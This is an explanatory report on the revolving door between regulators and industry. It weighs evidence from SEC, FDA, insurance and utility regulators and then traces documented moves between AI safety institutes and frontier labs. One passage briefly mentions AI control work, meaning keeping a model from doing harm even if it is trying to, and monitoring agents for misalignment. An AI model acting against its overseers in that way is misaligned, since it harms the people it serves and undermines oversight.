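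Shive and Forster found no similar drop in risk when a firm hired an executive with no regulatory background or one from an agency that didn't regulate it. Risk also did not fall when other banks elected a firm's chief executive to the board of a regional Federal Reserve Bank, which gives the executive regulatory experience without the firm hiring anyone.

That last result suggests that a firm's decision to hire matters more than regulatory experience itself. A firm that has decided to become safer might recruit a former regulator to help, but would have cut its borrowing anyway. Shive and Forster think some firms make these hires at a regulator's request. They adjusted for recent regulatory actions, but that could miss pressure a supervisor applied in private.

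They also looked for favours more directly, and found little evidence of less enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. But they could see only public actions, and concluded that any quid pro quo was "not flagrant". Supervisors usually deal with banks in good standing through informal measures that they don't disclose. An examiner could therefore spare a future employer a private warning, or give it a better grade, and these data would not show it.

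Also, the study is about executives, some of whom may have left their agency many years and several jobs earlier. Investors' views of them are weak evidence of how a mid-level examiner behaves in the months before leaving.

### Fifty-five drug reviewers

The best-known figure on the revolving door in drug regulation comes from a research letter that Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad published in *The BMJ* in 2016. They identified the medical reviewers who assessed cancer and blood-disease drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2001 and 2010, then searched LinkedIn, the medical database PubMed and other public sources for the reviewers' later jobs.

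According to Time's *Is the FDA Too Cozy With Drug Companies?*, of the 55 FDA reviewers Bien and Prasad studied, 27 were still in their roles, two worked at the agency and also held other appointments, and 15 had left to work for or advise the drug industry. Bien and Prasad could not determine what some of the others were doing.

Reports of the result used two different percentages. KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* explained that the 15 reviewers who went to industry were 27% of all the reviewers but more than half of the 26 who had left. These numbers are so small that a few untraced reviewers could change either share noticeably. If four more of the 26 had gone to industry, the shares would be 35% and 73%.

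Neither percentage measures how the reviewers did their jobs. Bien and Prasad did not report whether the 15 had approved more drugs than their colleagues, asked companies fewer questions, or been more lenient with the firms that later hired them. Prasad told Time that overt collusion was unlikely, but he worried that a reviewer with a possible industry career in mind might be less likely to put their "foot down". The count doesn't test that concern, which is the rent-seeking hypothesis.

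Later writers have sometimes treated the count as proof of bias. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites the 15 of 55, then describes the expectation of future employment as creating bias among FDA staff. It also reports that 66 of 107 physicians who advised the FDA on drug approvals received payments from drug companies, an arrangement known as a "pay-later conflict". This figure is also a count, and it comes without a comparison of the advice that the paid and unpaid physicians gave.

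To use the FDA figure as a test, a researcher would need to compare the reviewers' decisions, for example by checking whether drugs recommended by the 15 later needed more safety warnings than similar drugs recommended by colleagues who stayed.

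## What changes when post-employment restrictions apply

Researchers who compare leavers with stayers have difficulty telling whether officials are lenient to win a job or lenient by temperament. A change in the rules on later jobs can help. If a city forbids former restaurant inspectors to contact the inspection department for a year, every inspector becomes less useful as a hire for a restaurant chain. Inspectors who had been lenient to win a job should then become stricter, while those who are lenient by temperament should not change.

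The test works only if the rule is introduced for reasons unrelated to the inspectors' behavior. It also covers only the part of a future job's value that the rule takes away. Most of the restrictions researchers have studied let officials take an industry job but limit what they can do in it.

### A restriction that depends on salary

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses a pay threshold in American federal law. For a year after leaving, senior officials whose basic pay reached the threshold ($172,400 in 2021) may not contact their former agency on someone else's behalf to influence it, or represent or advise foreign entities.

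An SEC lawyer above that line who joins a law firm can advise clients in the background, but can't write to the SEC on their behalf or attend meetings with its staff. A colleague paid $1,000 less faces only the narrower rules that apply to everyone. An official who hopes to leave therefore has a reason to stay below the line by turning down a promotion or accepting a smaller pay rise. If many officials do this, salaries cluster just below the line, which economists call bunching. The pattern is visible while officials are still in government, and it includes those who never leave.

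To see how to measure it, imagine an agency with 2,000 staff, where salaries away from the line suggest that about 20 people should be in each $1,000 band near it:

| Pay relative to the line | Expected staff | Actual staff |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $5,000 below | 100 | 150 |
| Up to $5,000 above | 100 | 50 |
| $5,000 to $10,000 above | 100 | 100 |

The 50 extra people below the line match the 50 missing above it, and the gap ends $5,000 above the line. Someone at the far edge of the gap gave up $5,000 a year to stay below the line, but others gave up less, so the average was closer to $2,500. Half of the 100 people expected in the gap moved, so 50% count as "strategic" under this method, though those 50 people are only 2.5% of the agency's staff.

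### How much bunching there is

Kalmenovitz and colleagues obtained almost 22 million yearly payroll records for 2004 to 2021. They fitted a smooth curve to each agency's salaries, excluding those near the salary threshold and allowing for the usual clusters at the top of each pay grade. Of the 166 agencies with enough data, 33 had statistically significant bunching at the threshold. When the researchers repeated the test with a fake threshold $20,000 lower, they found significant bunching in only two agencies.

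The 33 agencies include the SEC, the FDIC and the Internal Revenue Service. As a group, they have more freedom from political supervision than the other agencies, and the industries that lobby them pay better. The National Gallery of Art, which regulates no industry, also showed significant bunching, while the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency did not.

Across the 33 agencies, the average sacrifice at the edge of the gap was $6,388 a year in 2022 dollars, and the average strategic share was about 50%. The study's abstract summarizes this as 49% of regulators sacrificing 7.4% of their wage potential, and *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) repeats the claim. The 7.4% is relative to the average salary in each agency, but people near the line earn far more than average, so the sacrifice is about 3.5% of their pay. The 49% applies to people who would otherwise have earned slightly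 more than the line. Extending it to everyone else assumes that junior staff think about later jobs in the same way. Only 4.3% of staff in these agencies ever had salaries within $5,000 below the line, and some of them would have earned that anyway.

The estimates for single agencies are also imprecise. The SEC's strategic share was 36%, with a standard error of about 33 percentage points. When the researchers used a slightly more flexible curve, bunching remained significant at only 20 of the 33 agencies and became significant at eight others, and the average strategic share fell to 28%.

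The researchers also worked out how attractive a private job would have to be to justify the sacrifice. In the simplest version of their model:

Δw ÷ w = λθτ ÷ (r − μ)

The left side is the pay given up at the edge of the gap, as a share of the threshold salary. On the right, λ is the yearly chance of a private offer, θ is the value of a private job as a multiple of government pay, and τ is the share of later private earnings lost to the restriction. The discount rate on future income is r, and wage growth is μ.

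At the SEC, the sacrifice was $22,000 on a salary of about $185,000, or 12%. With λ at 11.8%, τ at 2.9%, r at 10% and μ at 1.8%, θ is 2.8, so a private job looks almost three times as attractive as staying. At the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks, θ is only 0.1. That is hard to believe, because the same method classifies 100% of the relevant staff there as strategic.

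### Is the restriction the reason?

The best evidence that staff keep their pay below the threshold for post-employment restrictions comes from the SEC, whose staff were exempt until April 2014. Their salaries showed no significant bunching at the threshold during the exemption, but a large cluster appeared just below it afterward. In Congress, a 2007 law barred staff who earned at least 75% of a member's salary from lobbying their former employers for a year after leaving. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that congressional staff sorted themselves below that threshold.

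Demand for officials' knowledge also mattered. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 directed several agencies to write new financial rules, their staff became 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to be just below the line, but no more likely to be just above it.

Weak performance does not explain the clusters well. The officials in them had received more promotions than other fairly senior staff, and their bonuses were about 22% larger. As their pay neared the threshold, their yearly chance of promotion fell by 2.8 percentage points with each extra $5,000, or about a third of the average chance. Their chance of a bonus did not fall significantly.

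They were also 5 percentage points more likely to leave government than colleagues with the same agency, occupation, city and starting year. Those who left were more than twice as likely as other leavers to register as lobbyists, although fewer than 1% did so.

### What bunching says about conduct

Regulators can plan for a later job without doing favours to get one. Kalmenovitz and colleagues tested for leniency in two ways, and neither test is as convincing as the evidence on pay.

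The better study follows about 600 SEC enforcement lawyers whose pay between 2010 and 2017 was within $5,000 of the line. Ending the exemption reduced outside job prospects only for lawyers above the line. If those prospects had been making lawyers lenient, the lawyers above the line should have become tougher relative to those below it.

From 2014, the yearly chance that a lawyer above the line filed an enforcement action rose by 35 percentage points relative to lawyers below the line in the same office. The average chance was about a third. The chance of filing a contested case rose by 31 points, while the change for settled cases was not significant. The researchers took this as evidence of capture.

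In the version with the fewest adjustments, however, lawyers above the line filed at about the same rate as before, while those below it became 40 percentage points less likely to file. This is odd because the restriction didn't apply to lawyers below the line. One possible reason is that more lawyers were now sharing the same supply of cases, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of lawyers sharing cases in each office.

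A harder problem is that the lawyers could choose which side of the line to be on. The share below it rose from 64% before the change to 94% afterwards. Based on the published shares, only about 60 of the yearly observations after 2014 came from lawyers above the line. These lawyers may have had no plans to leave and been keen to bring cases anyway, in which case the result would again reflect selection.

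The result does not necessarily contradict deHaan and colleagues' finding that departing SEC lawyers won tough outcomes, because a lawyer could win tough penalties and still bring fewer cases.

In the other test, the 33 agencies had about 15% fewer paperwork rules than the rest. The agencies do very different jobs and the test adjusts for none of the differences, so it is weak evidence of leniency. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, one of whom also worked on this study, found evidence in the other direction. Regulators who move between government and industry enforce more strictly than those who don't, although that comparison has the usual selection problem.

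### Simulating a longer ban

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their model to estimate what other policies would do in these agencies:

| Policy | Change in leniency | Change in people willing to work there |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year restriction | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| No restriction | +1.7% | +0.18% |
| Leniency costs officials twice as much, through closer monitoring | −50% | −4.1% |

In the model, a longer restriction does little because officials can avoid it by keeping their pay just below the threshold that triggers it. At the SEC, leniency would rise slightly, because officials who gave up more pay would try harder to make up for it in a later job.

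The model is built on the assumption that leniency raises private pay, so it can't show whether this is true. The estimated effect on recruitment also depends on an assumed response to pay, and the results vary between versions of the study. According to a summary from Drexel LeBow, a business school, removing all restrictions would raise leniency by almost 3% and labour supply by only 0.07%.

### Electricity prices

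American states adopted post-employment restrictions in different years, so researchers can compare what happened in a state after a new law with what happened over the same years in states without one.

*What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) examines whether state revolving-door laws affected electricity prices between 1960 and 1996. State utility commissioners regulate these prices, and a commissioner who hopes to work for a power company might allow higher ones. The laws covered large parts of each state's workforce and almost never mentioned utility commissioners, so states probably did not pass them because of electricity prices. Law and Long also tested whether prices, costs, incomes or politics predicted which states would adopt a law, and found no significant link.

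On average, the laws had no significant effect on any type of price. In a year-by-year analysis, industrial customers paid about 5%, 7%, 6% and 9% less in the first four years after adoption, but the effect then disappeared. Household and commercial prices did not change significantly at any point.

Even the temporary fall may be smaller than it looks. In the same analysis, industrial prices were already 3% to 4% lower in each of the five years before the laws, though those differences could be due to chance. Compared with the year before adoption, the later fall was only about 1 to 5 percentage points.

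Law and Long suggest that industrial customers gained because they were organised enough to take advantage of the power companies' reduced influence. They offer two reasons why the gain faded. Power companies have thin margins, so commissioners eventually have to let them pass on higher costs. The companies may also have found other ways to influence commissioners, such as campaign contributions. Lower prices aren't always a sign of better regulation, because they can discourage investment, as in Salant's model.

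### Insurance commissioners

Insurance provides more direct state-level evidence on regulators' conduct. Each state's insurance commissioner decides when to examine an insurer's finances and what to do about the results. An examination can take eight months and cost the insurer millions of dollars. If the insurer has to restate its accounts as a result, its credit rating may suffer.

*The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) traced the careers of 271 insurance commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018. The 37% who later worked in insurance carried out about 9% fewer examinations a year while in office than the other commissioners. They were also less likely to examine an insurer early, even when it was losing capital, which counts against the idea that they did fewer examinations because they were better at choosing whom to examine.

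To see whether job prospects were the reason, Tenekedjieva looked at 14 changes to post-employment laws in 12 states, 13 of which tightened the rules. Most of the changes concerned lobbying, representing others before the official's former department, or helping firms the official had regulated. After the rules tightened, commissioners who later joined the industry examined insurers significantly more often relative to other commissioners. The increase appeared about a year after the new law, with no sign of it beforehand.

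The results of the examinations changed too. Before the rules tightened, examinations of large insurers, the most likely future employers, were 4.1 percentage points less likely to force a restatement under these commissioners than under others. Afterward, they were 1.5 points more likely to force one. The change across all examinations was not statistically significant. Tenekedjieva concludes that selection alone can't explain the earlier leniency.

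This is the best evidence that restrictions change how regulators treat firms, but it has two weaknesses. One is that the study identifies industry-bound commissioners by the jobs they later took, and the laws could also affect who takes those jobs. Suppose five commissioners are heading for insurance jobs, and the two most lenient want to be lobbyists. If a lobbying ban leads those two to work outside the industry, the remaining three will look stricter as a group even if no commissioner treats firms differently.

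Restatements after early examinations also became 8.4 points more likely under commissioners who never joined the industry. Some of them may have hoped for an insurance job too. But states often tighten ethics rules after a scandal, which can also bring new officials and closer press attention, and these could make every commissioner stricter even if the law had no effect. Comparing the two groups accounts for pressure that affects all commissioners equally, but not for a scandal that puts more pressure on those with close ties to insurers. The electricity study has the same gap, because its check on electricity prices and politics did not include scandals.

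Officials can also react before a law takes effect. Florida's insurance commissioner resigned in December 2022, days before a stricter lobbying law began, and took a job representing the industry at a lobbying firm, according to Consumer Federation of America (2023).

### Who takes the job and how long they stay

Restrictions make public jobs less valuable to people who plan to leave them. Law and Long looked for this effect among 97 utility commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Commissioners whose state barred them from later working on their old cases had served 3.2 fewer years than the others (the average was 6.6 years). They were also 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job next.

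Shorter service makes sense under such a rule, since every extra year adds to the list of cases a commissioner can't work on later. But this part of the study compares states at the time people left, and doesn't follow each state before and after its law. States that passed strict rules may have had less experienced commissioners all along. *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with restrictions had less expertise, but the same limitation applies.

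The evidence on who applies is stronger for politicians. In *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026) compared states that introduced post-employment restrictions for legislators at different times, and found that fewer new candidates ran for office afterwards. Technical regulators might respond differently, because their knowledge of how to inspect an insurer, for example, is more useful to an employer than the skills that win an election.

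Japanese ministries offer comparatively low pay and early retirement, but they attract recruits by promising nearly all of them a secure or lucrative job afterwards, according to *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025). A ban on these jobs would greatly reduce officials' lifetime pay. The prospect of such jobs also gives officials a reason to please future employers.

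Some drawbacks would take many years to appear. Tenekedjieva points out that insurance commissioners are typically in their mid-40s and can't easily change careers when a law changes, but that younger people might decide never to join the government. Payroll records and career histories don't include people who never applied.

### Benefits and costs compared

| | Outcome | Estimated effect | Comparison |
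|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | SEC lawyers filing a case | 35 points more likely, relative to unrestricted colleagues | Before and after 2014 |
| Benefit | Large insurers having to restate accounts | From 4.1 points less likely under industry-bound commissioners to 1.5 more | Before and after state laws |
| Benefit | Industrial electricity prices | 5% to 9% lower for four years, then no clear effect | Before and after state laws |
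| Cost | Utility commissioners' time in office | 3.2 years shorter | Between states |
| Cost | Utility commissioners' expertise | Lower | Between states |
| Cost | New candidates for state legislatures | Fewer | Before and after state laws |

The benefits are better measured than the costs. All three benefit estimates come from changes over time, while the evidence on regulators' expertise and length of service comes from comparisons between states. Even so, a loss of able applicants could outweigh a modest increase in strictness, and researchers probably couldn't detect that loss with the current evidence.

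These studies may also understate what a well-enforced rule would do. Donald Trump's first administration banned its appointees from lobbying their former agencies for five years, but Public Citizen's *Slowing the Federal Revolving Door* found little evidence that the administration enforced the ban or that many appointees knew about it. A before-and-after study of that rule might find no effect because officials ignored it. Enforcement is less of a concern for the federal salary threshold, since officials who pass up promotions to avoid a restriction evidently take it seriously. State cooling-off periods also vary, mostly from six months to two years, so an average across states can hide the effect of a strict law among several weak ones.

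Utility commissions are the only regulators covered here with evidence on both the benefits and the drawbacks of post-employment restrictions. The benefit to industrial customers faded after four years, while the shorter terms appeared among commissioners who left as late as 2005. Taken at face value, these findings suggest that the benefit didn't justify the shorter terms, but the evidence consists of a small price effect and data on 97 careers.

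## Documented moves between AI safety institutes and frontier labs

No published study appears to match AI safety institute staff to their judgments about particular companies, as Tenekedjieva did with insurance commissioners. The public record consists of a few people's careers, pieced together from biographies, government notices and news stories. It includes job titles and dates but no decisions, so it can't show whether anyone softened a judgment to please a lab.

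The best-documented cases are these:

| Person | Earlier career | At the institute | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, then DeepMind | UK: research director from 2024, later chief scientist | Left in 2026 to start a nonprofit |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK: chief technology officer from 2023 | Still there in July 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | US: head of AI safety | Still there in July 2026 |
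| Collin Burns | OpenAI and Anthropic | US: chosen as director in April 2026 | Lost the post within days |
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House | US: first director, until February 2025 | Anthropic |
| Tomek Korbak | Anthropic | UK: researcher | OpenAI, until October 2026 |

Five of the six had worked for a lab before the institute hired or chose them, but only Kelly and Korbak went to one afterwards. So the worry that testers go easy on a future employer applies to only two documented departures. The other four cases are about whether people who come from industry continue to favour it. All six are fairly prominent, however, and junior staff may move in different proportions.

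### From labs to institutes

Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He agreed to join the British institute in December 2023 and started the following April. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he moved mainly because progress on safety was too slow compared with progress in AI, and because very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. He thought most people at the labs meant well but were under constant market pressure to put speed ahead of caution. He also described the move as a personal relief, because safety work inside a lab can also speed up AI development. These don't sound like the motives of someone seeking experience that would help him return to a lab. But the institute published the piece on its own website, and it ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

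Two years later, Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that when he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he would want to do belonged inside the companies, which had more computing power and better access to the newest models. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames his "AI lab blinders". He thinks company safety teams settle on a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly through groupthink, and that independent researchers could explore the rest.

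Irving's account is first-hand evidence that people can bring a lab's outlook into government without wanting another job at a lab. But it concerns research priorities, and he doesn't suggest that he judged any company's model too kindly. Such an outlook would also be hard to detect with the methods used on patent examiners. Someone who shared the labs' general assumptions would apply them to every lab, so comparing how that person treated DeepMind and Anthropic would not reveal the outlook.

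People who join an institute from a lab can have influence quickly. Within days of starting, Irving was advising on the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary safety promises by AI companies, to make sure the technical details were right. Governments need advisers who know what labs can realistically do. Someone who recently worked at a lab is likely to know this, but may also have absorbed the labs' view of what is reasonable to ask.

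Irving gave family reasons for leaving. He was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he planned to start a nonprofit for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. He would also stay on as an adviser to the institute. Although he had worked at two labs and could offer them years of government experience, he chose not to return to either. This is only one case, but it shows that testers have options besides the labs.

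Leung was OpenAI's governance lead until 2023, when she became the British institute's chief technology officer, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025). Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment, has a senior technical post at the American centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026).

That article also comes closest to providing evidence about conduct. When labs release a model, they usually publish a document describing its tests and known weaknesses. Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by the American centre. The British institute was therefore reporting faults in OpenAI's model while the institute's chief technology officer was a former OpenAI manager.

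This is weak evidence against the idea that Leung's background made the institute timid, because the labs write these documents and decide what to include, and nobody outside knows what the institute looked for and missed. The difference between the two institutes is also weak evidence about their staff, since both had former OpenAI people in senior technical jobs, but the British one had more than three times as many employees.

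### Hogarth's shares

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of what is now the British institute in June 2023, when it was still a government taskforce. He owned shares in several companies whose products it might examine. The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), explained how he handled these shares in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*.

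The department decided that his investments in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI fell directly within the taskforce's work. He sold his shares in the first three and made arrangements to prevent himself from gaining personally from his Stability AI shares. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that the department did not consider in scope.

Hogarth sold the shares for what they had been worth when he became chair, regardless of their value on the day of the sale. To use invented numbers, if a holding was worth £100,000 in June 2023 and £400,000 when he sold it, he would get £100,000. He therefore couldn't profit from anything that happened to these companies after his appointment, including anything the institute did.

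He kept his job at Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope. He also agreed not to share non-public information from the institute with outside interests, and to step aside from government purchasing decisions involving companies he had a financial interest in.

These measures deal well with conflicts of interest from shareholdings, because a department can require people to sell shares. It has no similar way to remove a tester's hope of being hired by Anthropic in two years, and that hope appears on no register. The sale also did not change Hogarth's opinions or friendships, and he had presumably invested in Anthropic because he thought well of it.

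### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct its testing centre, then replaced him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had started the job.

Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall. According to a correction, the story originally said Burns would leave the centre, which would mean he was already there. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, wrote that the administration dismissed him after just days on the job. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, described Burns as "ousted just four days into his tenure".

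Both versions could be true, since a new director can hold the title while still completing the paperwork. In a statement that doesn't settle the matter, the department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said it had decided to go in a different direction.

The reason is also disputed. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Goldman recounts that unnamed officials told reporters nobody had informed them of the appointment. Transformer attributed the decision only partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Khanna asked the department to explain its reasons by 1 September.

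The reports suggest that Burns's connection to Anthropic seems to have mattered because of the administration's quarrel with the company. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. None of the reports describes a concern that Burns would be lenient. A government might reasonably worry about putting a former Anthropic researcher in charge of testing Anthropic's models, but the administration could have asked him to step aside from decisions about the company, much as DSIT asked Hogarth to do with purchasing.

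After the affair, anyone who wants a long career at the centre has a reason not to seem friendly to Anthropic, which could lead staff to judge its models more harshly. A researcher studying whether staff favour future employers would have to allow for this opposite pressure. For example, if testers treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, they might be hoping for jobs at OpenAI, or they might be afraid of the White House.

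### From an institute to a lab: Elizabeth Kelly

Kelly's move looks most like the classic revolving-door case. As the first director of the US institute, she oversaw the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal. She announced her departure in February 2025, and the Daily Beast reports that she joined Anthropic in March.

The agreements were not obviously a favour to the companies. They exposed each company's unreleased models to government testers, although a company might also welcome the credibility of being tested. Kelly also reached an agreement with OpenAI, which suggests that Anthropic did not get special treatment, but someone who would be happy to work at either company has a reason to please both.

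The change of administration could also explain the timing of Kelly's departure, whether or not a lab was offering a job. Kelly had worked on AI policy in Joe Biden's White House. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the institute's future was unclear.

At Anthropic she became Head of Beneficial Deployments, a job that Concordia's short biography, *Elizabeth Kelly*, describes as working to ensure that AI benefits all humanity. The biography also lists senior posts at a financial technology start-up and at Capital One Investing, which bought the start-up, so she had commercial experience to offer as well as government contacts. If Anthropic was paying for influence over the new administration, she was a poor choice. Goldman suggests that the company's hiring of former Biden officials may have worsened its relations with Trump's technology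 advisers.

The Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog group, argues instead that AI companies hire Biden's former staff to be on good terms with people who may return to power under a future Democratic president. This is plausible, but it concerns what the companies hope to gain later, not whether Kelly did anything for Anthropic while running the institute. Finding that out would require comparing the terms of the two agreements and how the institute handled each company's results, and establishing when Anthropic first discussed a job with her.

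### From a lab to an institute and back: Tomek Korbak

Korbak moved from Anthropic to the British institute and then to OpenAI. At Anthropic, Korbak trained models to be honest. At the institute, Korbak worked on AI control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, and on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. At OpenAI, Korbak worked on monitoring AI agents for signs of misalignment, according to *Tomek Korbak*, a profile from the research training programme MATS.

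All three jobs were in safety research, and the profile doesn't say that Korbak ever judged a particular company's model for the institute. A researcher who develops methods has fewer chances to favour a company than a tester who decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The institute's research is also useful to every lab. Irving writes that no developer had control-type protections when the institute began this research, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced some. Labs may therefore want to hire people like Korbak simply for what they know.

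In October 2026 OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

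Korbak's dispute with OpenAI over an outside evaluator doesn't show that Korbak was tough on labs while in government, because it happened after Korbak had left the institute and people behave differently in different jobs. Its effect on current institute staff could matter more. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, officials watch how a firm treats their predecessors and adjust their own behaviour. Testers who believe Korbak may conclude that OpenAI doesn't want employees who are open with evaluators, while those who believe OpenAI will conclude only that it enforces its confidentiality rules.

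### Officials who make AI policy

Some moves cited in discussions of AI's revolving door involve officials who set policy or build software for the government. These officials might be able to help a company through a contract or a regulation, but they don't decide whether its model is dangerous.

DSIT publishes the applications it has decided from officials who want to take outside jobs. Its list for 2025 has six people, and three of them went to companies in the AI industry:

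- **Daisy McGregor**, deputy director for international AI policy, left on 28 February and joined Anthropic's policy division in London on 18 March.
- **Imran Shafi**, a director responsible for AI policy, left on 1 June to become chief strategy officer at Nscale, which builds data centres and is not a frontier lab.
- **James Lowe**, head of AI engineering, left on 1 December and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day.

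The department attached conditions to all three moves. McGregor's move comes closest to a conflict of interest, because the government had just signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic when she left for the company. It is unclear from the entry whether she had worked on that agreement while in government.

Matt Clifford, who also faced questions about a conflict of interest, was the Prime Minister's AI adviser until the end of July 2025. Markson reports that he left for personal reasons. He was an adviser, not a tester, so his case is not evidence of how the institute evaluates models.

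The distinction is less clear for his successor, Leung, who took over as adviser in August 2025 while remaining the institute's chief technology officer. The government described the new role as partly about using AI to deliver economic growth. Leung was therefore helping to run an organisation that looks for dangers in AI models while advising the Prime Minister on how to benefit from them. Holding both roles could create pressure to be lenient, even without any prospect of a job at a lab.

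### Counts of former officials

The closest thing to a systematic study is Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (October 2026). It followed 27 former federal chief AI officers, who had overseen how their agencies used AI, and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them.

If the same is true of institute staff, much of the movement into labs would be people continuing in a field they had already chosen. Irving and Korbak fit this description, since both worked on AI safety at a lab before joining the institute and stayed in the field when they left. This pattern would count against the regulatory schooling hypothesis, but it wouldn't rule out rent-seeking, because a tester who came from a lab and hopes to return may be careful not to damage that career. The 27 officers also had no role comparable to judging whether a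 lab's unreleased model was safe.

Larger counts can mislead about how common these moves are. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 senior Biden administration officials who had gone to the AI industry. Nine days later, the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total above 100, including 22 at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. The group built its list by searching for former officials who now worked at AI companies, so the list can't show what share of officials joined the industry. It covers chip makers, lobbying groups and investment firms as well as labs. The officials came from across the government, and most had nothing to do with testing AI.

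Pirate Wires, a technology publication, instead looked up 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy. It found that most of the leading ones had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to the AI industry. The two results are compatible, since a hundred people can join an industry while most of their colleagues go elsewhere.

The Revolving Door Project also acknowledges that cuts and political attacks on the civil service may have forced out some senior officials who had intended to stay. Officials who didn't expect to leave had little reason to do favours for a future employer.

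### The pay gap

How tempting a lab job is depends partly on how much more it would pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that specialists at the British institute earn less than they would in the private sector. In the United States, the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists uncompetitive pay among the main obstacles to hiring AI experts.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, assumed a salary of $195,200 for technical staff when it estimated what a properly funded American centre would cost. That is the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. IFP thought the centre would need to pay senior researchers and team leaders more to compete with industry, and pointed to special hiring powers that would allow this. The $195,200 is a budget assumption, not a record of what the centre's staff earn, and IFP doesn't compare it with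 what labs pay.

Suppose a lab would pay a tester $400,000, an invented figure that is $204,800 more than the centre pays. Raising the tester's chance of getting that job by 5 percentage points would be worth about $10,000 for each year spent in it. For a patent examiner who could move from $104,000 at the patent office to $160,000 at a law firm, the same increase would be worth $2,800 a year. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners favoured prospective employers even with this smaller pay gap.

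A large pay gap could also have the opposite effect by changing who applies. People who leave a lab for a government salary have already given up money for something else, and may be less tempted by it later. Staff who join the institute straight from university haven't made that choice. This is a reason to record where staff came from as well as where they go.

### The missing list of leavers

Neither institute publishes a full list of the people who leave, with their roles and next employers. The UK institute is part of DSIT, but none of the six job titles on the department's 2025 list includes its name. Korbak's time there is easy to trace because of an online profile and a public firing. If a tester moved quietly to a lab, the only public record might be a line on a personal website, and a move to a university might attract even less attention.

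A full list would show what share of departing staff go to labs, how long they stay at the institute first, and whether the people who came from labs are the ones who return. To judge whether anyone had been lenient, a researcher would also need to know which companies' models each person had tested, what they had concluded, and what someone who wasn't leaving had concluded about the same models.

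## How far the findings apply to people who test AI models

SEC lawyers who left for law firms had won tough outcomes, while patent examiners went easy on the firms that later hired them. Testing AI models resembles each of these jobs in some ways, and bank examination in others:

| | SEC lawyers | Patent examiners | Bank examiners | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Can sue and win penalties | Can grant or refuse a patent | Grade banks, and their agencies can issue binding orders | None over releases; labs give access voluntarily |
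| Individual discretion | Small for trial lawyers, large for directors | Large | Considerable for whoever leads the inspection | Large over methods, but shared within a team |
| Visibility of decisions | Court cases are public, dropped inquiries are not | Public, with the examiner's name | Confidential | Mostly unpublished |
| Likely employers | Many law and consulting firms | Dozens of law firms | Many banks | A few frontier labs, plus nonprofits, auditors and universities |
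| Pay gap | Large, by one model's estimate | Fairly narrow | No reliable estimate | Unmeasured but probably large, and partly in shares |
| What the employer buys | Mostly skill, perhaps contacts | Skill, though examiners act as if goodwill counts too | Knowledge of supervision, perhaps goodwill | Skill at finding flaws; the value of goodwill is unknown |

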